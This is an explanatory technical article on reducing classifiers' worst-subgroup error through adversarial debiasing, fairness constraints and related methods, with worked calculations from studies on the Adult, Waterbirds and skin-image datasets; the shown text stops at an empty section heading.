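# Adversarial debiasing, fairness constraints and mixup as ways to reduce a classifier's worst-subgroup error

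## What worst-subgroup error is and why ordinary training leaves it high

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a skin photograph benign or malignant, or a census record high or low income. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average error, the share of all test cases it gets wrong. That average can be low even when the classifier fails badly on one group of people or cases. Worst-subgroup error, or worst-group error, is the error rate on whichever group fares worst. Researchers have tried to reduce it by changing how classifiers are trained. Some methods remove information about group membership from what the classifier computes, some limit how far the groups' losses may differ, some train directly on the worst group's loss, and some train on blends of examples.

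In a well-known study, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ for classifying faces as male or female. They ran the tests in spring 2017 on images of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's classifier was wrong on 12.1% of faces overall, but on 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error was 6.3% overall and 20.8% on darker-skinned women, and Face++'s was 10.0% overall and 34.5% on darker-skinned women. All three companies have since replaced the versions tested.

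How high the worst figure comes out depends on how finely the auditor divides people up. IBM's error was 20.3% for women as a whole and 22.4% for darker-skinned people as a whole, so neither split alone would have turned up the 34.7%. MIT News reported a still finer cut: for women with the darkest of six skin types, two of the systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, about what a coin toss would give. Worst-group error is therefore always relative to a list of groups that somebody has drawn up. (Longer lists have smaller groups, whose error rates are harder to measure reliably.)

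### Measures of error and of equality

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when a prediction is close to the true label and large when it is far off. Counting mistakes would be more direct, but the count moves in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the classifier h with the lowest average loss over all n training cases:

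minimise over h: (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input for case i and yᵢ its true label. Nothing in the formula refers to groups. A group is a set of cases that share a sensitive attribute such as sex or skin type, or that share both an attribute and a true label. The group label is the record of which group a case belongs to. Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction, Y for the true label, A for the attribute, G for the group and p(g) for group g's share of all cases. The usual measures are then:

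- Error of group g: err(g) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = g)
- Average error: Σ p(g) × err(g), summed over the groups
- Worst-group error: the largest err(g)
- Accuracy gap: the largest err(g) minus the smallest
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every value a
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every a, both for y = 1 (true positives) and for y = 0 (false positives)

The IBM audit shows how the first two are related. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. Weighting the four error rates by those shares gives 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3, or about 12.1%. Darker-skinned women account for roughly 7.4 of those 12.1 points, which the overall figure doesn't show.

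Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group, whereas accuracy gap, demographic parity and equalized odds measure equality between groups. To see the difference, suppose group 1 makes up 80% of cases and group 2 makes up 20%, and a developer can choose among three models.

| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Average error | Accuracy gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
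| A | 10% | 20% | 12% | 10 points | 20% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% |
| C | 12% | 17% | 13% | 5 points | 17% |

Model A has the lowest average error, B has the smallest gap, and C has the lowest worst-group error. Moving from A to B closes the gap completely, but only by raising group 1's error while group 2's stays the same, which critics call levelling down. Moving from A to C lowers group 2's error by three points and raises group 1's by two. If a paper reports only a smaller gap, readers can't tell whether its method produced a model like B or one like C.

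The table doesn't show which model satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, because both depend on the kind of mistake as well as the number. For example, if half the people in each group deserve a positive prediction, and model B's mistakes are all false negatives in group 1 and all false positives in group 2, then 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 receive a positive prediction. The true-positive rates are 60% and 100%. These gaps badly violate demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively, even though the two groups have the same error rate.

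Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds because they saw two faults in demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the two groups' approval rates matched. They noted that this can happen without ill intent when training data on the second group are scarce. Second, when two groups repay loans at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, but Hardt and colleagues point out that it also permits a useless classifier that rejects everybody, since its true-positive rate is zero in every group.

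### The recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of public datasets, two of which are tables of personal records. Adult has 32,561 census records in the version used in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), and the task is to predict whether a person's yearly income exceeds $50,000. ACSIncome has the same task but uses newer US Census survey data, available through the Folktables software package. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on Folktables and supplies definitions for up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups, which suggests how much freedom researchers have in choosing which subgroups to consider.

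The other datasets contain images. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes. Researchers pick one attribute to predict and another, usually gender, to define groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. HAM10000 has about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions, which researchers sort into benign and malignant and often group by the patient's age. Fitzpatrick17k has about 17,000 images of skin conditions, labeled by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that Buolamwini and Gebru used.

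Only about 14% of the cases in the two skin datasets are malignant, so a classifier that called everything benign would be about 86% accurate. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) therefore reports AUC for both. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so a worst-group AUC of 85% does not mean that 15% of that group's cases are misclassified.

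### Why one group's error stays high

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Ordinary training minimises an average, and an average weights each group by its size. For a group that makes up 2% of the training data, the training loss is

0.98 × (loss on everyone else) + 0.02 × (loss on the group)

If the group's loss doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, the total rises by 0.01. A fall of just over 0.01 in everyone else's loss cancels that out. So when a classifier cannot fit all cases equally well, ordinary training will increase the small group's loss if doing so reduces everyone else's by more than 1/49 as much. A classifier that got every member of the group wrong could still be 98% accurate.

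The smallest groups in the standard benchmarks make up less than 2% of the training images. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land (about 1.2%), and in CelebA, 1,387 of 162,770 show blond men (under 1%). Sagawa and colleagues put a heavy penalty on large network weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Ordinary training on Waterbirds then fit mainly the majority, reaching 97.6% accuracy on the training set as a whole but 35.7% on its worst group.

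Having few cases hurts a group in another way too. Chen and colleagues split the expected error of a group into three parts:

err(g) = noise(g) + bias(g) + variance(g)

Variance is the error that comes from training on one sample rather than another, and it tends to be large where examples are scarce. Bias is the error of a model too rigid to capture the group's pattern even with plenty of data. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded features. On the Adult dataset, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40%, without any fairness method.

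Small groups do not always have high error, though. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients, 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, including White patients, who made up 70.8%. The smaller groups tended to have errors near the top or bottom of the range.

Some groups are harder to predict from the recorded features. On Adult the harder group is men, who are the majority. Chen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate that the lowest achievable error is between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. They also proved that when noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their expected errors unless it has more information or makes worse predictions than it could. Better training can reduce bias and variance, but reducing noise requires new measurements.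 Among executives and managers in Adult, the classifier wrongly predicted a low income for 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain less of the variation in women's pay in those jobs, and that a finer breakdown of managerial occupations could help.

Spurious correlations are the remaining cause, and the one that Waterbirds isolates. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the training data but fails in cases that matter. Water behind a bird predicts "waterbird" 95 times out of 100 among the training waterbirds, and a network that relies on it will misjudge a gull in a forest. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found the following for ordinary training on new test cases:

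| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The weighted average cannot explain these figures by itself, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% even for the worst group. Training had not sacrificed accuracy on the small groups to improve it on the large ones, and the failure appeared only on new cases. One plausible explanation is that a large network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land while still using the background to classify everything else, which doesn't help it classify a new image of a waterbird on land.

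### Two ways of drawing the groups

Studies that report "worst-group" figures define the groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues define them by attribute and label together, which gives Waterbirds four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Tan and colleagues use the attribute alone, so the same dataset has two groups, birds on water and birds on land. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, while Tan and colleagues report 84.2%.

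Most of that difference may not come from the classifiers. Suppose waterbirds make up a fifth of the test birds on land, and a model correctly classifies 60% of them and 99% of the landbirds there. Its overall accuracy on land is about 91%, which mostly hides the failure on waterbirds. Equalized odds still detects it because it is computed separately for each true label. On Tan and colleagues' equalized-odds scale, where higher means closer to parity, ordinary training scores 66.5 on Waterbirds and 97.6 on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, although the accuracy gaps are nearly the same (2.9 and 2.3 points).

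Average accuracies on Waterbirds are also unsafe to compare between papers. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues reweight their results to match the uneven training set, which raises the average. On CelebA, the task can differ too. Sagawa and colleagues predict blond hair and report a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for ordinary training, while Tan and colleagues predict wavy hair and report 83.8%. Because the tasks differ, the higher number is not evidence of progress.

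### Where training-time methods fit

Interventions can change a classifier's training data, its training procedure or its outputs. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications on tabular data, of which 212 changed the training procedure, 123 changed the data and 56 adjusted the outputs, with some doing more than one.

Changes to the data include resampling, reweighting and correcting labels. Chen and colleagues would first collect more cases or better features, since that can help the worse-off group without reducing accuracy for the other. Other methods change the outputs but not the trained classifier. Hardt and colleagues, for example, set a separate score threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, so that equalized odds holds. Their method needs each new person's group label when making a decision, which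 an organisation may not have or may not be allowed to use. Chen and colleagues also object that randomising predictions is indefensible in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

Training-time methods typically need group labels too, but they use them during training. In the set-up of Sagawa and colleagues, the finished classifier is not given the group label of a new case. The stages sometimes overlap. Tan and colleagues class mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples, as a change to the data, but the averaging happens during training, with new pairs for each batch.

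## Adversarial debiasing, or training against a network that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks together. The predictor is the classifier that the developer wants to use. The adversary takes something the predictor has computed and guesses which group the case belongs to. Training adjusts the predictor to make its labels more accurate and the adversary's guesses worse. If even the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' sizes alone, the predictor's output carries no information about the group. This is a form of equality between groups, but it does not guarantee a low error for any of them.

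### From censored representations to gradient reversal

Deleting sex or race from the inputs doesn't hide it, because other inputs are correlated with it. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, instead trained a network to produce a representation (the internal vector a network computes from an input) from which the sensitive attribute is hard to recover. Their system has four parts. An encoder turns the input into the representation, a decoder reconstructs the input from it, a predictor estimates the true label from it, and an adversary estimates the attribute from it. All four share one loss:

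L = c₁ × (reconstruction error) + c₂ × (adversary's success) + c₃ × (prediction error)

Training changes the adversary's weights to raise L and all the other weights to lower it. The first and last terms are needed because, with the middle term alone, the encoder could output the same vector for every person, which would hide the group perfectly but be useless.

Edwards and Storkey tested the method on the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute, and on about 100,000 US hospital records, with race as the attribute and readmission as the label. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its demographic-parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. Their models beat an earlier method based on clustering people, and the difference was significant for most values of t. This score rewards a smaller gap regardless of which group's predictions changed to close it.

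They took their inspiration from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which addressed a different problem. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues wanted a classifier trained on one source of data, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as real photographs. They trained a representation from which a second network could not tell the source. Their practical contribution was the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the representation and the second network. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass, when training works out how each weight should change, it multiplies the gradient by a negative number. The second network therefore gets better at identifying the source while the layers beneath it change in the direction that makes this harder, within one ordinary training pass.

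Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, used gradient reversal on the Adult dataset and asked which records the adversary should learn from. An adversary that learns from people at all income levels pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, while one that learns only from high earners pushes it towards equal true-positive rates for men and women, which is half of equalized odds. The experiments broadly matched this theory. Using equal numbers of men and women in the adversary's data reduced the gaps more and made ten repeated runs agree more closely, but it also lowered accuracy. In most cases, training the adversary on only 500 records with group labels, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect on the gaps, which is useful where group labels are expensive or private.

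### One training step

The version that later work usually cites comes from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. Their adversary receives the predictor's final output and not an internal representation. Write W for the predictor's weights and U for the adversary's. Each step of training takes a small batch of cases and does the following:

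1. The predictor computes an output Ŷ for each case. This has to be a probability such as 0.8, because a bare yes or no would give training no gradient to follow.
2. The adversary takes Ŷ and outputs its own probability that the person is, say, a man.
3. The program computes two losses. L_pred compares Ŷ with the true label, and L_adv compares the adversary's guess with the group label.
4. The program changes U to reduce L_adv, which makes the adversary better at guessing.
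5. The program changes W to reduce L_pred without reducing L_adv, and if possible while raising it.

The last step is possible because the adversary's input is the predictor's output, so its loss L_adv depends on the predictor's weights W as well as on U.

The developer discards the adversary after training, so the finished classifier needs group labels only if they are among its inputs. Zhang and colleagues usually let the predictor use the sensitive attribute, and their experiment on the Adult dataset includes sex as an input.

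### The three terms of the update

Let g be the gradient of L_pred with respect to W, and h the gradient of L_adv with respect to W. Ordinary training moves W a small distance against g. Zhang and colleagues replace g with a combination of three terms, where η is the step size:

W ← W − η × (g − proj_h g − αh)

proj_h g = ((g · h) / (h · h)) × h

The first term, g, reduces the prediction loss. The second is the projection of g onto h, the part of g that points along h. Subtracting it leaves the part perpendicular to h, and a small step in that direction does not change the adversary's loss. The third term moves W in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, and α sets the size of that move.

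Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 3), h = (1, 0), α = 1 and η = 0.1. Only the first weight affects the adversary. To a first approximation, a loss changes by its gradient multiplied by the change in W:

| Terms in the update | Change in W | Change in L_pred | Change in L_adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| g alone (ordinary training) | (−0.2, −0.3) | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| g − αh (gradient reversal) | (−0.1, −0.3) | −1.1 | −0.1 |
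| g − proj_h g | (0, −0.3) | −0.9 | 0 |
| g − proj_h g − αh (full rule) | (+0.1, −0.3) | −0.7 | +0.1 |

The projection prevents the outcome in the second row, where training penalizes helping the adversary but the adversary's loss still falls because the prediction task has a stronger effect on the update. Without the projection, this happens whenever g · h is greater than α(h · h). Under the full rule, the adversary's loss rises by ηα(h · h) whatever g is. Zhang and colleagues keep the third term because the projection alone never raises the adversary's loss, and the randomness of training on small batches would then probably lower it.

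The projection can also remove a useful part of the update. If g were (−2, 3), the prediction task's update would already move W in a direction that raises the adversary's loss, and the projection would remove that movement. Gradient reversal would then change the prediction loss by −1.5 and the adversary's loss by +0.3. The full rule would change them by −1.1 and +0.1, which is worse for both.

The size of α matters under either rule. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) notes that if α is too low, the model only minimises its prediction error and does not debias.

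### What the adversary receives, and what fooling it proves

The adversary receives only the prediction Ŷ for demographic parity, but both Ŷ and the true label Y for equalized odds. Men in the Adult dataset have high incomes more often than women, so even a perfectly accurate Ŷ helps predict a person's sex. When the adversary also has Y, Ŷ improves its guess only if Ŷ carries information about sex that true income doesn't. Training then penalises only this additional information, which equalized odds rules out.

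The proof that fooling the adversary gives parity uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the adversary knows only the groups' shares. The lowest average log loss it can reach is then the entropy of the attribute, H(A). About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, which makes H(A) about 0.64 in natural-log units. An optimal adversary that also knows Ŷ reaches the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ). A standard result says that

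H(A | Ŷ) ≤ H(A), with equality only if Ŷ and A are independent.

If an optimal adversary's loss equals H(A), the entropy of the group attribute A, the predictions are independent of A, which is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label Y and its loss equals H(A | Y), the predictions are independent of A given Y, which is equalized odds.

The word "optimal" is essential. Zhang and colleagues note that fooling a linear adversary shows only that no linear relationship remains. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that after training against a weak adversary, a stronger one may still find some of the bias.

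A separate proposition gives conditions under which training reaches this point. It assumes that L_adv is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights U and concave in the predictor's weights W. It also assumes that some W gives everyone the same output, that some U is optimal when Ŷ is uninformative, and that both networks converge. The adversary then finishes with no advantage from seeing Ŷ. If it did worse than it could by ignoring Ŷ, its weights would still be moving towards ignoring it. If it did better, the predictor's weights would still be moving towards the constant output. Either movement would contradict the assumption that both networks have converged.

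In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not meet these assumptions and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. Users of ready-made versions may not find this out. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of five fairness toolkits and found that readers need advanced knowledge of the field to work out whether the adversarial methods in AIF360 and Fairlearn offer any guarantee.

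A classifier can also fool the adversary while still using group membership. Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial dataset whose inputs are a group indicator r (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement u that is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression learned a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary for demographic parity, the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the effect of group 1's higher average u.

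### What happened to each group on Adult

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict high income on Adult, once with an adversary for equalized odds and once without. The adversary was a small formula that could learn to sharpen Ŷ into a yes or no, so it could detect unequal decisions as well as unequal probabilities. On 16,281 test cases, accuracy was 86.0% without the adversary and 84.5% with it. The debiased model nearly met equalized odds, with false-positive rates of 6.5% for women and 7.0% for men, and false-negative rates of 44.6% for women and 43.5% for men. Neither difference was statistically significant.

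Zhang and colleagues also published the counts of right and wrong predictions for men and women, from which one can work out each group's error:

| Group | Test cases | Error without adversary | Error with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 5,421 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| All men | 10,860 | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Women with low incomes | 4,831 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Women with high incomes | 590 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
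| Men with low incomes | 7,604 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Men with high incomes | 3,256 | 36.7% | 43.5% |

With groups defined by sex alone, error rose for both men and women after adversarial debiasing. Men had the higher error both before and after. The accuracy gap shrank from 10.3 points to 7.3, but only because women's error rose more than men's.

With groups defined by both sex and true label, women with high incomes were the worst-off group in both runs. The ordinary model missed 265 of these 590 women, and the debiased model missed 263. The false-negative rates for men and women became nearly equal because the debiased model missed 222 more men with high incomes, which is an example of levelling down. Only men with low incomes clearly improved, with 164 fewer errors, while women with low incomes had 193 more.

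Some of these errors may not harm the person concerned. If a lender used a predicted high income as a reason to approve a loan, some of the women with low incomes might welcome the mistake. The model predicted high incomes for 11.8% of women, up from 8.2%, and for 21.9% of men, down from 25.4%. A developer who cares about who receives positive predictions could reasonably call that progress, but not one who wants to lower worst-group error.

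The result comes from one training run of each kind, using a very simple predictor. The significance tests account for chance in who was in the test set, but not for variation between training runs.

### When training does not converge

Even this result took some adjustment, because training at first got stuck in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing α during training helped, and set it to the square root of the step number t. To avoid divergence, they also made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The product of the two, which determines how far each step moves against the adversary, therefore shrinks as 1/√t. They still call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make it diverge.

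Training is difficult because the two networks have opposed losses, so each network's update changes the loss surface for the other, whereas ordinary training uses a fixed surface. In a minimal example, each network has one weight and L_adv = U × W. The adversary lowers this product and the predictor raises it, and the only resting point is U = W = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, they spiral outwards, and their distance from that point grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. This loss meets the proposition's convexity and concavity conditions, so those conditions don't guarantee convergence, which has to be assumed separately. Steps that shrink as 1/t keep the spiral from growing without limit.

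In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) proved that ordinary gradient descent can lose its convergence guarantees in the closely related setting that Ganin and colleagues studied. They replaced it with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow a curve more accurately in small steps. Training became more stable, and results improved by up to 3.5% with fewer than half the iterations. Their experiments tested transfer between data sources, not errors across groups of people.

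The encoder and adversary can also become unbalanced. Edwards and Storkey observed that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients. They tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

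Another failure is mode collapse, in which the predictor gives almost everyone the same label. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to that toolkit's implementation of the Zhang method, reports it as a real problem on Adult. The guide's first model, trained for demographic parity with near-default settings, predicts a high income for 51.5% of men and 2.1% of women, a gap of 49 points. That is much wider than the actual gap of about 19 points in the test data that Zhang and colleagues used.

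A second tutorial, Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, adds a growing α, a shrinking step size and a check every 50 steps. The checks show how much one run can swing:

| Check | Accuracy | Share predicted to have high incomes | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.5% | 59.9% | 0.03 points |
| Second | 79.6% | 5.2% | 0.00 points |
| Third | 80.9% | 9.0% | 0.35 points |

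The gap is tiny at every check, although the three models behave very differently. About 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have a gap of zero and an accuracy of about 76%. The later two models are close to that. Training stopped at the third check because the model met the tutorial's targets for accuracy and parity, which did not include the share of high-income men it missed. On test data, that model predicted a high income for 10.2% of men, although about 30% of men have one, so it must have missed at least roughly two-thirds of high-income men. The ordinary logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues missed far fewer, at 36.7%.

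Researchers who use the method as a baseline have had trouble with it too. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared it on the Adult dataset with two methods that add a penalty for group differences directly to the loss. Adversarial debiasing reached 81.6% accuracy with a demographic-parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points, while a plain parity penalty reached 82.4% with a gap of 1.3 points. The paper attributes adversarial debiasing's larger variation in accuracy to the difficulty of adversarial optimisation. The comparison favours the paper's own method, and a better-tuned adversary might have done better, though needing that much tuning is a drawback.

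### Putting the adversary on the representation

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proposed a design known as LAFTR. It has the same four parts as Edwards and Storkey's system, and its adversary also works on the representation. Madras and colleagues had in mind a data owner who sells representations to other companies. The owner can't control which classifiers those companies train, so the representation itself has to limit how unequal any of those classifiers can be.

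LAFTR gets such a limit by changing the adversary's objective. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises

(its accuracy on group 0) + (its accuracy on group 1) − 1

Suppose a classifier built on the representation approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary could copy its decisions, guessing group 0 for everyone approved and group 1 for everyone else. It would guess correctly for 60% of each group and score 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the classifier's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high as any such copy, so its score is an upper limit on the parity gap of every classifier built on that representation. A similar objective, with one term for each combination of group and label, limits the equalized-odds gap.

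The objective also gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. Madras and colleagues constructed an unbalanced dataset on which the usual log loss misleads the adversary and theirs does not. But they acknowledge that their loss can be hard to optimise with gradients, and they attribute uneven results in parts of their experiment on the Adult dataset to unstable adversarial training.

They tested the guarantee on insurance and medical records of over 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the attribute. They trained an encoder with an adversary, froze it, and then trained new classifiers on its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim, without any fairness measures. LAFTR had the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten tasks. Its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of an ordinary classifier trained directly on the data, but it lost some accuracy. An adversary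 that received only the final output, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, produced representations that transferred no better than those from a simple fairness penalty.

The representations still contained some group information. When Madras and colleagues trained a new network to guess the age group from LAFTR's representation, it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Networks trained on the other methods' representations were right 78.4% to 78.7% of the time.

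### Conditioning on the true label

To handle spurious correlations, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) requires the classifier's output to be independent of the attribute only among examples with the same label. On the Waterbirds training set, for instance, an adversary could guess the background from a perfect classifier's output about 95% of the time, even if the classifier never used the background. An adversary that enforces plain independence would penalise this classifier, but one that enforces independence among birds of the same type would not. Reimers and colleagues prove the point for linear processes and argue that it extends to others. They note that their model of the problem doesn't fit cases where the attribute really does affect the label, as when pregnancy affects absence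 from work.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, also compare like with like, using two adversaries, one for cases with a positive true label and one for cases with a negative one. Part of their motivation is a proof that plain independence forces errors on at least one group when the groups' shares of positive labels differ. They make a second change, which bears directly on worst-group error. Instead of the average error, their predictor minimises the balanced error, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Once equalized odds holds, those two rates are the same in every group, and each group's error is a weighted average of them:

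err(a) = P(Y = 0 | A = a) × (false-positive rate) + P(Y = 1 | A = a) × (false-negative rate)

No group's error can then exceed the balanced error, so reducing the balanced error lowers the upper bound on the worst group's error. That bound can be far above the actual error. For the debiased Adult model of Zhang and colleagues, it would be about 51%, while men's actual error was 17.9%. The formula also shows why men still had a higher overall error than women in that model, although false positive and false negative rates nearly matched between the two groups. The model misclassified high earners more often, and they make up 30% of men but only 11% of women. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues on an imbalanced dataset, their method was the only one to equalise the groups' error rates, but its overall performance was lower as a result.

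Researchers still train adversaries on representations. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for assigning treatments, trains one on a hidden layer. Its proof that treatment decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute holds only at the global optimum of the game between the two networks.

Even when the adversary fails to guess the group, as intended, little may change for the worse-off group. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained four kinds of network to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In data from 118,971 students on the mathematics platform Eedi, the ordinary models ranked answers less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support, with an AUC 1.8 to 2.3 points lower than for other students. They then added an adversary with gradient reversal. At full strength, the adversary's loss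 was within 0.005 of what it could get by guessing from the groups' shares alone. At a weaker setting on a second dataset, it learned to guess the group in at least one model, so the failure at full strength was not a fault in the code. Yet in every configuration that preserved accuracy, the area between the two groups' performance curves stayed essentially the same. An adversary that does no better than chance suggests that the hidden features are distributed similarly in both groups, but those features can still predict answers less well in one of them.

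## What removing group information can and cannot do for the worst-off group

When adversarial training for demographic parity succeeds completely, the classifier predicts positive for the same share of every group. If the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of truly positive members, some of those predictions must be wrong. The difference in base rates sets a minimum for the groups' errors.

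### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the proof, b₀ and b₁ are the base rates, and q is the share of people who receive a positive prediction, which demographic parity makes the same in both groups.

1. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive cases only through mistakes. So err(0) ≥ |b₀ − q| and err(1) ≥ |b₁ − q|.
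2. Going from b₀ to b₁ by way of q is never shorter than going directly. So |b₀ − q| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.
3. Together these give err(0) + err(1) ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

It follows that at least one group's error is no lower than half the difference.

In the Adult test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men have high incomes. Under demographic parity, the error rates for women and men therefore sum to at least 19.1 percentage points, so the worse-off sex has an error rate of at least 9.5%. For example, a classifier that predicted a high income for 20% of each sex would be wrong about at least 9.1% of women and 10.0% of men, even with perfect information.

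An ordinary classifier's errors may already sum to more than this lower bound, though. The ordinary model of Zhang and colleagues had error rates of 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, which sum to 24.5 points. The theorem does not rule out another model that reaches demographic parity with lower errors for both. It proves a loss only when the errors would otherwise sum to less than the base-rate difference. Partial parity also lowers the bound, to the base-rate difference minus the remaining demographic-parity gap.

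To see what happens in practice, Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult with an adversary on its last hidden layer, and gave the adversary's loss more and more weight. They report the sum of the two sexes' errors and the difference between them, from which one can work out each error:

| Weight on the adversary | Demographic-parity gap | Error, men | Error, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% |
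| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 19.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Men had the higher error throughout, and no weight reduced it. A weight of 5 removed more than four-fifths of the parity gap and added about half a point to men's error and one and a half to women's. Raising the weight to 50 hardly changed the gap but added roughly another three points to each group's error. Across both increases, the sum of the two groups' errors rose from 27.5 to 36.0 points. The bound does not explain that rise, because in this version of the data it never exceeds 19.7 points.

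Zhao and Gordon also proved a result more favourable to removal. The difference between two groups' errors is at most the sum of the noise in the groups' labels, the distance between their distributions of features, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. If the labels have little noise and the same rule suits both groups, a representation that looks the same for both will bring their error rates close together. But removing group information reduces only the distance between the distributions. On Adult, the errors of men and women stayed 10.6 to 11.6 points apart at every weight, which the paper attributes to noise and to differences between the best rules. The same factors could explain why Dang and colleagues' adversary barely changed the gap between their two groups of students.

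### Conditional removal and base rates

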